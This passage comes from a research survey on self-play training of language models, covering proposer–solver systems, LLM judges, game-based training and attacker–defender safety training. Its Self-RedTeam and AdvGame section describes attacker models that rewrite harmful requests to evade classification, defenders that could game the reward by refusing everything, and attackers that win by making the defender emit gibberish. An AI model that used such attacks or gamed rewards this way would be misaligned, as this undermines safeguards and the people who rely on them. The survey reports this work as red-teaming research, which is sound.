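| Evolutionary search over programs | +50.5 | 25.2 |
| Repeated revision, with opponents' code | +159.8 | 37.7 |
| One attempt, with descriptions of opponents | +130.2 | 66.7 |
| One attempt, with no information on opponents | +135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Without information about its opponents, the model wrote programs that did well on average but lost to one bot by 614 throws. Including the top five opponents in the prompt generally worked better than including only those with enough weight in the equilibrium. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the prompt included only that program and the model wrote a narrow counter to it. K = 1 causes the same problem in Core War.

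The neural-network version also kept a population of opponents but did far worse, so a population is not enough if the learner can't find good responses to it. None of these figures is a count of cycles, and the loss to whichever of the 43 bots won by the most is only a lower limit on what an opponent trained to beat the mixture could win.

### Rings among trained networks

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) counted cycles among players whose weights change. The players are small networks trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens, so the results apply to language models only by analogy. Each network trained in a league of fixed opponents and frozen copies of itself. The five training recipes differed in which players the network first learned to copy and which opponents it then faced.

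Fifty agents played a round robin with 500 games per pair. Among the top 20, 15% of trios formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some of these cycles are probably noise, because 500 games cannot reliably separate two nearly equal agents. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin, and chance alone would produce at most about five such results.

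The top 20 then met in a playoff with 2,000 games per pair, and one agent won all 19 of its matches. Rings can therefore exist among other agents even when one agent beats everyone. The agent with the second-highest rating won 53.9% of its games but lost 11 of its 19 matches, because it won by large margins and lost by small ones.

The recipes also ranked differently depending on the opponent. A-plus differs from recipe A in one setting, which made at least 40% of opponent choices come only from the fixed opponents. B-grpo started from copies of six checkpoints of a single algorithm.

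| Recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Its win rate against a rule-based bot | Average playoff rank out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 7.3% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 14.8% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 11.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

A-plus ranked first against all four outside opponents (two language models, the rule-based bot and a random player), but its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar suggests that training an agent mostly against copies of itself teaches it to beat similar players, while training against fixed opponents prepares it for unfamiliar ones. No experiment tested this explanation, and each recipe had only one random seed. Nine of the playoff's 20 agents also came from B-grpo, so a low rank there largely reflects losses to that recipe.

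### Recycled questions in R-Zero

The players in those games all have the same role. For proposer–solver training, where the roles differ, the closest study is *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which examined what R-Zero's proposer wrote over successive iterations. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording within a batch fell during training, so the questions were becoming more varied by that measure.

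Comparing questions with those from earlier iterations gave the opposite result. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier questions, and the share it labelled duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Both figures are probably too high, because the prompt told GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two questions that need the same core method. Part of the rise is also expected, because close matches become easier to find as the archive grows. But under the same test, the share in the researchers' own system, R-Diverse, fell from 59% to 53%.

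R-Diverse makes two changes. The first is a memory bank that stores a numerical representation of every earlier question of suitable difficulty. The proposer loses reward if a new question is too close to any stored question or to the bank as a whole:

$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac12\,[\text{highest similarity} - 0.5]_+ + \tfrac12\,[\text{average similarity} - 0.25]_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A question whose highest similarity is 0.9 and whose average is 0.45 loses 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The difficulty reward is at most 0.5 in this system, so the penalty removes more than half of it. The solver also gets 30% of its training questions from the bank, to keep it from forgetting old material.

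The second change compares questions by the skills they require instead of their wording. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function that solves it, with the numbers as inputs and neutral variable names. For example, suppose a farm's chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and the question is how many are rabbits. The function solves x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94. A similar question about motorcycles and cars, with totals for vehicles and wheels, produces almost the same function. A second model converts each function to a vector, and the angle between two vectors measures how similar the questions are.

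The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 42.58 |
| R-Zero, three iterations | 49.07 |
| R-Diverse, three iterations | 50.68 |
| R-Diverse, five iterations | 52.59 |
| R-Diverse without the memory bank | 49.62 |
| R-Diverse without the skill measure | 50.50 |

R-Zero fell back to 42.9 by its fifth iteration, almost to where it started, while R-Diverse improved at every step. That steady improvement is less certain than it looks because one of the benchmarks, AIME 2025, is very noisy. Accuracy on it was 11.7%, then 2.2%, 6.3%, 16.0% and 11.0%. Between the third and fourth iterations, AIME 2025 alone added 1.4 points to the average, which rose by less than 1 point overall.

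Li and colleagues call the recycling "mode cycling", but recycled questions do not form a ring of strategies. In a ring, the solver would have to get worse at an old type of question, so that an old proposer could beat it again. R-Zero's proposer can reuse a question type even if the solver hasn't got worse at it, as long as the solver's answers still agree about half the time. The duplicate test also doesn't distinguish a proposer that left a topic and came back from one that never left. If it never left, the failure is closer to the "tunnel vision" that Wei and colleagues describe.

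Rematches between iterations can settle whether there is a ring, and the *R-Diverse* paper contains the data for its own system. The researchers sampled 200 questions from each of five successive proposers, took the correct answers from GPT-4o, and gave the questions to every solver. These are the solve rates for three of the iterations:

| | Solver 1 | Solver 3 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer 1** | 55.0% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
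| **Proposer 3** | 47.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| **Proposer 5** | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.5% |

The proposer and solver from each iteration count as one agent here, as in the earlier comparison of whole agents. Agent 5 solves 60.5% of agent 1's questions and agent 1 solves 41.0% of agent 5's, so agent 5 leads by 19.5 points. The later agent wins all ten pairings of the five agents, by between 3 and 19.5 points, so there are no cycles. If the scores are split into ratings and a cyclic part, the cyclic part is at most about 2 points, which is within the sampling error for 200 questions.

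Proposer–solver training was almost entirely transitive in this run, but two things limit the result. Questions that GPT-4o answered incorrectly count as hard, which could make the later proposers look better than they are. R-Diverse also replays old questions to keep the solver from forgetting them. Testing R-Zero this way would be more revealing, because it has no replay and lost accuracy.

### Models that set tasks for each other

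Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, also found an orderly ranking, this time among models from different developers. Six models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Sonnet 4, played 50 rounds. In each round, every model wrote a short Python program, and all six predicted what each program would print. Each model was prompted to write questions that it could answer and its opponents could not. The correct answers came from running the programs in an interpreter.

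The researchers report that the comparisons were transitive and stable. Sonnet 4 ranked clearly first, and adding the two strongest models in either order did not change the ranking of the others. Questions written by the four weaker models were enough to tell the two stronger ones apart.

However, the method could hardly have found a cycle. The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed for matching video game players, which describes each player's skill by one estimate and its uncertainty. Like Elo, it produces a ranking whether or not the results contain cycles, and the researchers did not count trios in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

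Their data does contain some patterns that could contribute to cycles. On one question, Gemini 2.0 Flash was always right and the higher-ranked Sonnet 3.5 was almost always wrong. Most models also had their largest advantage over the others on questions they had set themselves, but only after the researchers removed questions that the setter could not answer, a step that favours the setter by design.

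The models differed widely in ability, and none trained during the tournament. Large gaps in skill hide a small cyclic component in the results, but in self-play the gaps are small because a model plays near-copies of itself. Gould and colleagues also found that giving models the results of earlier rounds barely changed the ranking, so these players were not yet adapting much to their opponents. *SKATE* is therefore good evidence that task-setting can rank quite different models, but weaker evidence about what happens when similar models train against each other.

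### Cyclic preferences in judges

The judge can also cause cycles, for example if it compares two answers on accuracy, brevity and tone and prefers whichever is better on two of the three.

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| **Answer B** | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| **Answer C** | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model trained on these preferences could cycle among the three indefinitely, even though the judge applies the same rule every time.

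Language models that act as judges do have non-transitive preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from trios of models in four scenarios and found such preferences in all four. There were generally more of them when the models were close in quality, as they are in self-play, which compares answers from nearly identical models. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent in every scenario. The paper attributes this to an inability to see differences in quality, so that its choices depend on biases instead. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to fix the problem with six prompt templates had achieved little.

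Most reward models cannot represent a ring at all, because they give each answer a single score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second component, using the same split into transitive and cyclic parts as Balduzzi and colleagues. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model scores answer y against answer y′ as

$$s(y,y') = \big[r(y) - r(y')\big] + v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')$$

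and an S-shaped curve turns the score into a probability. Here r is an ordinary quality score, v is a vector of length 1, and W is a matrix that makes the second term change sign when the answers swap places. With two-dimensional vectors, the second term is the disc game with every answer on the rim, apart from a scaling factor that depends on the prompt.

With a scaling factor of 1, three answers of equal quality spaced evenly around the circle each beat the next 70% of the time. The cyclic term never exceeds 1, so a fourth answer whose quality score is 3 points higher beats each of them at least 88% of the time. A purely cyclic model in two dimensions cannot represent an answer that beats all three, because a point on the circle beats only the points in one half of it, and three answers that form a cycle never all lie in one half. More dimensions help, but the researchers prove that for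 any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle for which the model cannot represent an answer that beats every member.

The test used artificial preferences among four answers. One answer beats the other three, which form a ring in which each beats the next. Both the hybrid and cyclic models first learned that the dominant answer wins, which settles three of the six pairs and raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. They then began to learn the ring. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a four-dimensional cyclic model and ended with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional cyclic model failed to learn the ring.

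The gains on real data are small. On RewardBench 2, where a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four answers, the hybrid built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for a single quality score. The length-1 constraint is meant to keep the two parts separate, but removing it raised accuracy from 70.67% to 71.25% with four-dimensional vectors. The separation is also incomplete. The vectors should average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part was probably also picking up some overall quality. Scores for picking the best answer also provide little evidence of how often real preferences form cycles.

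Huang and colleagues also use the split to schedule training. In round t, they multiply the quality part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The weights are therefore 2 and 0 in round 1, and 1.5 and 0.5 in round 4. They prove that the average of the policies from all T rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, with a duality gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

In practice they ran three rounds, so the cyclic part never got above 42% of its full weight. With a preference model built on Gemma 2B, the trained model won 44.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, compared with 43.00% when both parts had full weight throughout. GPT-4o mini judged the comparisons. The tested model came from the last round, and the proof about averages does not cover it.

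## Training on word games, board games, negotiation, and attack and defence

Some developers train language models on games with fixed rules, such as tic-tac-toe or a word-guessing game, hoping that the skills carry over to mathematics and logic. These games avoid two weaknesses of the proposer–solver game, since no player can set an impossible problem and neither side can tamper with the score, which is determined by the rules. It is less clear whether a model that learns to beat itself at a small game gains skills it can use elsewhere.

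### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained models on Adversarial Taboo, a game from 2021. The attacker receives a secret word and tries to make the defender say it unknowingly, but must not say the word first. The defender wins by working out the word and announcing it, but it has only one guess and loses if it is wrong. If nobody wins within five turns, the game is a tie. A program searches the transcript for the word and its variants, so the game needs no judge.

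In one sample game, the word is "momentum". The attacker asks what physics brings to mind, and the defender lists gravity, force, energy and motion. The attacker then asks which property keeps a ball moving in the same direction at constant speed. The defender says it is the ball's momentum, and loses. In another game, the word is "panda". The defender twice says it is unsure, collects hints about bamboo and black-and-white animals, and then guesses the word correctly.

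SPAG trains models in two stages. Small open models could not follow the rules reliably, so Cheng and colleagues first had GPT-4 play itself on 30,000 words and trained each model to copy the winners' moves. Each model then played a copy of itself on 50,000 words and was updated to make the winning side's moves more likely. The researchers left out losing moves because penalizing them made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. They repeated the self-play stage for three rounds and mixed in ordinary instruction-following data throughout.

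The table gives the average (a geometric mean) over eight benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning.

| Stage | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then ordinary fine-tuning | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

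Three rounds of self-play gained 1.4 and 1.0 points over models that had ordinary fine-tuning instead. This is a fairer comparison than the total gains of 3.4 and 2.5 points. Baichuan's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

When Cheng and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different rounds, later defenders did better, so there was no sign of cycling over this short run. Both models are now several generations old. SPAG trained its models on batches of games collected in advance, while its successors update the model as it plays and use more than one game.

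### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, with no imitation stage. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and each player gets one and then bets, calls or folds without seeing the other's. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods such as wheat and wood that each of them values differently. The same model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before every move. The reward, given only at the end of the game, is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

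Turning these results into updates is harder than it looks, because many games favour one side. By the end of training, the first player was winning 62% of SPIRAL's self-play games. Subtracting the average result over both players does not correct for this, since one player's 1 always cancels the other's −1 and the average is zero. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average b for each game G and role p, and measures each result R against it:

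$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p, \qquad \text{advantage} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 62% of games and loses 38%. The first player's average result is 0.24 and the second player's is −0.24. Subtracting each player's average from their result makes a win count as 0.76 for the first player and 1.24 for the second, who had the harder task. Without this subtraction, a win counts as 1 for either player, and part of every update reflects who moved first rather than how well they played. This noise cancels out over enough games, but training may fail before then.

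In SPIRAL, without the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it produced only a bare move such as "bet". Accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The updates then shrank to near zero, so the model stopped changing. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse". It is also a collapse in this report's sense, but they attribute it to noisy updates, which are unrelated to non-transitivity.

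With the separate averages, scores rose on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge that do not resemble the games. The table compares SPIRAL with a simpler use of the same games, in which the model copies 25,000 winning performances by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Original | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
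| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first of these SPIRAL scores was 44.5 ± 0.5 across three random seeds, so luck does not explain the gap. The large gains in the table all belong to base models, which have had little or no training to answer questions. The two models that had already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Ordinary training may therefore also teach much of what the base models learned from the games, such as working through a problem before answering.

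Liu and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that the model transfers habits of reasoning from poker to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and it calculated expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Finding these habits in both does not establish that the model transferred them.

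### Fixed opponents

SPIRAL's strongest evidence for self-play comes from comparing opponents. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 34.0 to 43.4. Training on the same game against a fixed model lowered the score, to 33.4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 against Mistral Small 3. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed opponent teaches the model to exploit that opponent's habits. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores did not improve. The initial 0% suggests another problem, that a model that loses every game has no winning moves to learn from. Self-play avoids this because one side usually wins.

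At every stage the paper lists, the self-play model won between 51% and 52% of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier. Either steady progress or cycling through strategies would produce that figure. The win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rose from 12.5% to 67.4% over the run, is a better sign of progress.

Even win rates against an outside opponent can hide large differences between models. Three versions of the model, each trained on one game, all won at least 97% of their games against Gemini 2.0 Flash at Pig Dice, a gambling game that none of them had seen in training. When the three played one another, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

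### More games

Follow-up work has mostly added games. In *Stratagem*, a 2026 successor to SPIRAL, training on several games beat training on a single game on six of nine benchmarks. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new games. The model writes only the rules, while fixed code handles the scoring and hidden information. A second model then rewrites the game from its description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. This produced 26 new games, which the researchers expanded into hundreds of variants by changing the rules, board size or text description.

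SPIRAL's running averages failed on this collection. Each variant has its own average, but most variants come up only a few times in a training run, so the averages are based on a few old games. Scores peaked within about 40 steps and then fell well below where they had started. GameSmith instead plays each selected game five times and compares each result with an expected score. This score combines the average of the other four results with a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and who moves first. The main runs weight the two equally. If the other four games averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, a result counts as good only if it is above 0.3. A further term adjusts for how strong the player's position already was at each move.

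With this change, self-play improved all four models tested. With the old averages, two of them ended up slightly worse than before self-play, even at their best checkpoints. Self-play on many small games can evidently fail for statistical reasons, even without cycling.

### Negotiation

The games so far are zero-sum, and the classical guarantees for self-play cover only such games. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested self-play outside zero-sum games with a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each player. They exchange messages, then privately submit which items they want. Each player scores the value of their share if the two claims are compatible, and both score zero otherwise.

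By changing only the reward, the researchers could make the same game cooperative or competitive. If X is a player's own score and Y is the other's, the player receives

$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own share. Liao and colleagues call this version semi-competitive because the players still need to reach a deal. With λ = 1, the game is cooperative and each player's reward is the total of both shares. With λ = −1, the game is strictly competitive and one player's gain is the other's loss. A deal worth 7 to one player and 3 to the other gives rewards of 7 and 3 in the semi-competitive version, 10 and 10 in the cooperative one, and 4 and −4 in the strictly competitive one.

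In each of ten rounds, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself and then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores. The researchers also paid people to play against the models.

| Version | Partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | people | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive | itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Semi-competitive | people | 0.8 | 4.9 |

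The "after" scores with people are the best from any round. In the cooperative game, scores with people began to fall before the tenth round.

Self-play training went badly when the game was strictly competitive. Average scores in self-play are always zero in this version, so Liao and colleagues had each round's model play 100 games against GPT-4. The models had overfitted to their own copies. They had become better at reaching deals with themselves but did not improve against GPT-4, and in early tests they routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

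This result is compatible with the theory, though it looks like the reverse of what the theory predicts. The theory predicts good play, which in this version may involve no deals at all. A player can always guarantee zero by refusing, so whoever would come out behind in an unequal deal does better to refuse it. The game therefore gives a model little reason to learn how to agree. Adversarial Taboo has a milder form of the same problem, because a cautious defender can keep replying that it is unsure.

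The higher scores overstate how much GPT-3.5 learned about negotiating. Liao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the model learning to follow instructions and stop making things up. Before training, it reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, and it often failed because it invented items or broke the rules. After training, it reached one in 96.4% of semi-competitive games and 91.0% of cooperative ones. Among semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise over the rounds of training (correlation −0.04). Only 49% of all semi-competitive games with people ended in a deal that could not have been improved for one player without hurting the other.

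### Opponents of equal strength

SPIRAL's fixed opponents were either completely random or, at first, much stronger than the model. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) varied the opponent's strength more finely. Its method, SCO-PAL, has a model play 1,000 matches against a chosen opponent in each of six games, including Connect Four, Nim and Liar's Dice. It rates each move in a given position by how often matches that included it ended in a win. The model then trains to prefer moves that won more than half the time over the rest.

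The opponents were a random player, the model itself, and a search program that looked ahead using 5 to 1,000 simulated games. Qwen2-7B-Instruct won 57% of its games against the random player, about half against itself, 35% against the weakest version of the search program and 5% against the strongest. Training on the games against itself gave the best results in later tests against four other opponents.

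Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the moves each match-up produces. When one side is much stronger, it wins repeatedly in the same few ways, so the games are less varied. Games against a strong opponent also contain very few good moves to copy. Self-play gave the most varied moves and the most even split between good and bad ones. The researchers also duplicated moves from games against the weakest search program to match the self-play data, either in number alone or in both number and the split between good and bad moves. This made results worse, so the variety itself seems to matter.

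The finding closely resembles the case for using problems of intermediate difficulty in proposer–solver training, and playing against a copy of the model provides that difficulty automatically. SCO-PAL collects its games before updating the model, so it is evidence for training against an evenly matched opponent, but not for training against one that improves during training. After training on self-play data, the model won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4. These tests cover only the six games, not transfer to mathematics.

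### Competition or more training

A model that improves after adversarial self-play may have learned from the contest, or it may have benefited only from more practice at reasoning. Several control runs provide evidence on this question.

Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on two guessing games with no adversary. In 20 Questions, one round of self-play after imitation raised the average score by 1.4 points, close to the 1.5 points from the first round of Adversarial Taboo. In a game about guessing a city, self-play lowered the average by 0.7 points. But imitation training on 20 Questions had already lowered the average by 2.7 points, so self-play recovered only part of that loss. The guessing games also cover fewer topics than Adversarial Taboo, which uses a list of 50,000 words. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether an adversary helps, though people usually cite it as evidence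 that one does.

SPIRAL includes a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems that have known answers.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Games | 44.5 |
| Mathematics | 46.0 |
| Games, then mathematics | 46.5 |
| Mathematics, then games | 48.1 |

Training on games gave slightly worse results than training on mathematics problems, which is still impressive because six of the eight benchmarks test mathematics. Training on both did better than training on either alone, but those runs were also longer. A run with twice as much mathematics training would show whether adding games helps more than adding mathematics.

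GameSmith separates the effects of imitation and self-play. Each model first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning, either on games or on an equal amount of other material, such as logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
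| Imitation, other problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| Imitation, new games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| Imitation, new games, then self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, which added between 4.8 and 17.0 points on the new games. Self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8. Imitation on problems with no opponent gave most of the same benefit as imitation on games, and on Mistral-Nemo it did much better. Li and colleagues did not run a matching control for the self-play stage, in which a model would get the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems after imitation.

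Self-play also had diminishing returns in Deal or No Deal. After GPT-3.5 had trained on good example games, self-play raised its cooperative score with people by only 6%, from 11.0 to 11.7.

These runs suggest that practice at reasoning and an opponent of similar strength help in training. They give much less evidence that competition itself helps. The cleanest test would keep the game and training budget the same and change only whether the players' interests conflict. Deal or No Deal comes closest, and its competitive version did worst, though possibly for reasons specific to games in which players can refuse to deal.

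### Attack and defence

In safety training, the game is designed to put the players in conflict. An attacker writes prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and a defender has to answer them safely. Developers usually alternate between finding attacks on a finished model and retraining it to resist them, so the defender learns to resist attacks only after they have been found.

Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025, trains an attacker and a defender at the same time, using one model for both roles (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*). The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to classify. The defender replies, and a separate classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The game includes harmless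 requests because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

The theory behind the system is a short theorem. If x is the prompt, y the reply and r a score between −1 and 1 for safety and quality, the game is

$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\ \max_{\text{defender}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]$$

At any Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The defender could average 0 by refusing every prompt, so its average at equilibrium must be at least 0. If its reply to some prompt scored below 0, the attacker would send only that prompt and push the average below 0, which is a contradiction.

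The theorem counts a response as safe if the scoring model accepts it, and a defender that refuses every request can meet that standard. The theorem also describes an end state that training may not reach. The actual reward has extra terms, such as one for keeping the original request's intent, so the game in the experiments is not exactly the one in the theorem.

The most informative experiment compared this attacker, which trained alongside its defender, with one that trained alone against a fixed defender. The attacker that trained alone came to rely on a few patterns, regardless of the request it started from. When GPT-4o sorted the prompts into 35 known tactics, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of that attacker's prompts, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the co-trained attacker's.

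Game theory explains this difference. Against a fixed defender, the best attack keeps working, so the attacker has no reason to try anything else. A defender that learns will come to block that attack, so the attacker has to find another. The co-trained attacker's prompts stayed varied when the researchers sampled them at successive points in training, which looks more like a mixed strategy than a cycle from one tactic to the next. Playing old attackers against new defenders would test this directly.

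A defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks quickly became almost perfect on those attacks but handled unfamiliar ones less well. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the original Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies 74% of the time, the defender trained alone 51%, and the co-trained defender 37%. On another set, DAN, both defenders gave harmful replies about 10% of the time. An automated attacker that plans over several turns still succeeded against the co-trained defender 66% of the time, compared with 76% before training. Both defenders also trained on ordinary conversation. Without that, self-play cut the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 36.9 to 21.0.

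### Why the attacker's reward need not be the defender's loss

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that Self-RedTeam's zero-sum design is a mistake. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Winning this way is too easy and teaches the defender nothing about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

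In their system, AdvGame, the attacker instead gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker no longer gains by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither complies nor deflects. Paulus and colleagues also use separate models for the two roles because, they argue, a model able to write attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender.

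The third change is that AdvGame's judge only picks the better of two replies. A language model scoring replies one at a time tends to give inconsistent numbers, which players can learn to exploit. The attacker writes two versions of a request, the defender answers each version twice, and each model trains to favour its winning attempts over its losing ones.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows give the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful reply, so lower is better. In the other rows, higher is better.

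| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Arena-Hard (general helpfulness) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed. Harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model also left about 30% of the harmless requests there unanswered, up from 1%. On DAN, AdvGame's 42.0% was worse than Self-RedTeam's 32.3%. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame to resist attacks in readable language. On Qwen, it did no better than Self-RedTeam against a method that searches for strings of characters instead.

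They also removed parts of the system one at a time, again on Qwen. The figures are percentages of harmful replies.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores replies separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

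The last version is closest to Self-RedTeam, since it keeps the single scores but has separate models and the new attacker reward. It beats Self-RedTeam on all three tests, mostly by modest margins, so those two changes probably help, though pairwise judging and weight averaging seem to help more.

A learning attacker made the least difference of all. When the attacker had learned only the required format, the defender kept most of its improvement and did clearly worse only on WildJailbreak and DAN. One reason may be that the defender sees the prompt before it replies. If the prompt shows whether the request is harmful, the best reply is the same whoever wrote it. One defender could then in principle be best against every attacker, like the solver that knew both algebra and geometry, and this would rule out cycling. The attacker would then be useful mainly for supplying prompts that the defender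 has not yet learned to handle.

Weight averaging made the largest difference on two of the three tests. In the full system, a copy of each model, with weights averaged over recent steps, writes the prompts and replies that both models train on. Without averaging, each model trains on what the latest versions produce. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models then overfit to recent changes. This could happen because the models cycle through strategies, each adapting to the other's latest one, or because of ordinary noise in the updates.

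## Training runs in which models set their own problems

In AdvGame, the defender kept most of its improvement even when the attacker had learned only the required format. Proposer–solver systems raise the similar question of whether a proposer helps by adapting to the solver or only by supplying endless practice. Several research groups have partly answered it by also training a solver with an untrained proposer.

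By 2025, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had become the standard way to train reasoning models. *LongZero* (2026) describes how some researchers then stopped using human-written questions.

### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero trains a model on small Python puzzles, each made up of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. For example, the program might square its input, with 3 as the input and 9 as the output. Zhao and colleagues get three kinds of task by hiding a different part each time.

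- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict 9.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that gives 9. An answer of −3 also counts, because the checker runs the program on the solver's input and compares outputs.
- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and has to write the program. The checker tests it on the other half as well, so a program that just lists the pairs it has seen will fail.

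Training starts from one program, which returns its input unchanged. Each round then has four steps:

1. The model, prompted as proposer, sees some of its own past tasks and writes a different program with an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. A task is valid if the program returns something without an error, avoids a list of packages that could harm the computer, and gives the same output twice.
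3. The same model, prompted as solver, attempts the valid tasks, and Python checks the answers.
4. One update to the shared weights combines the rewards from both roles.

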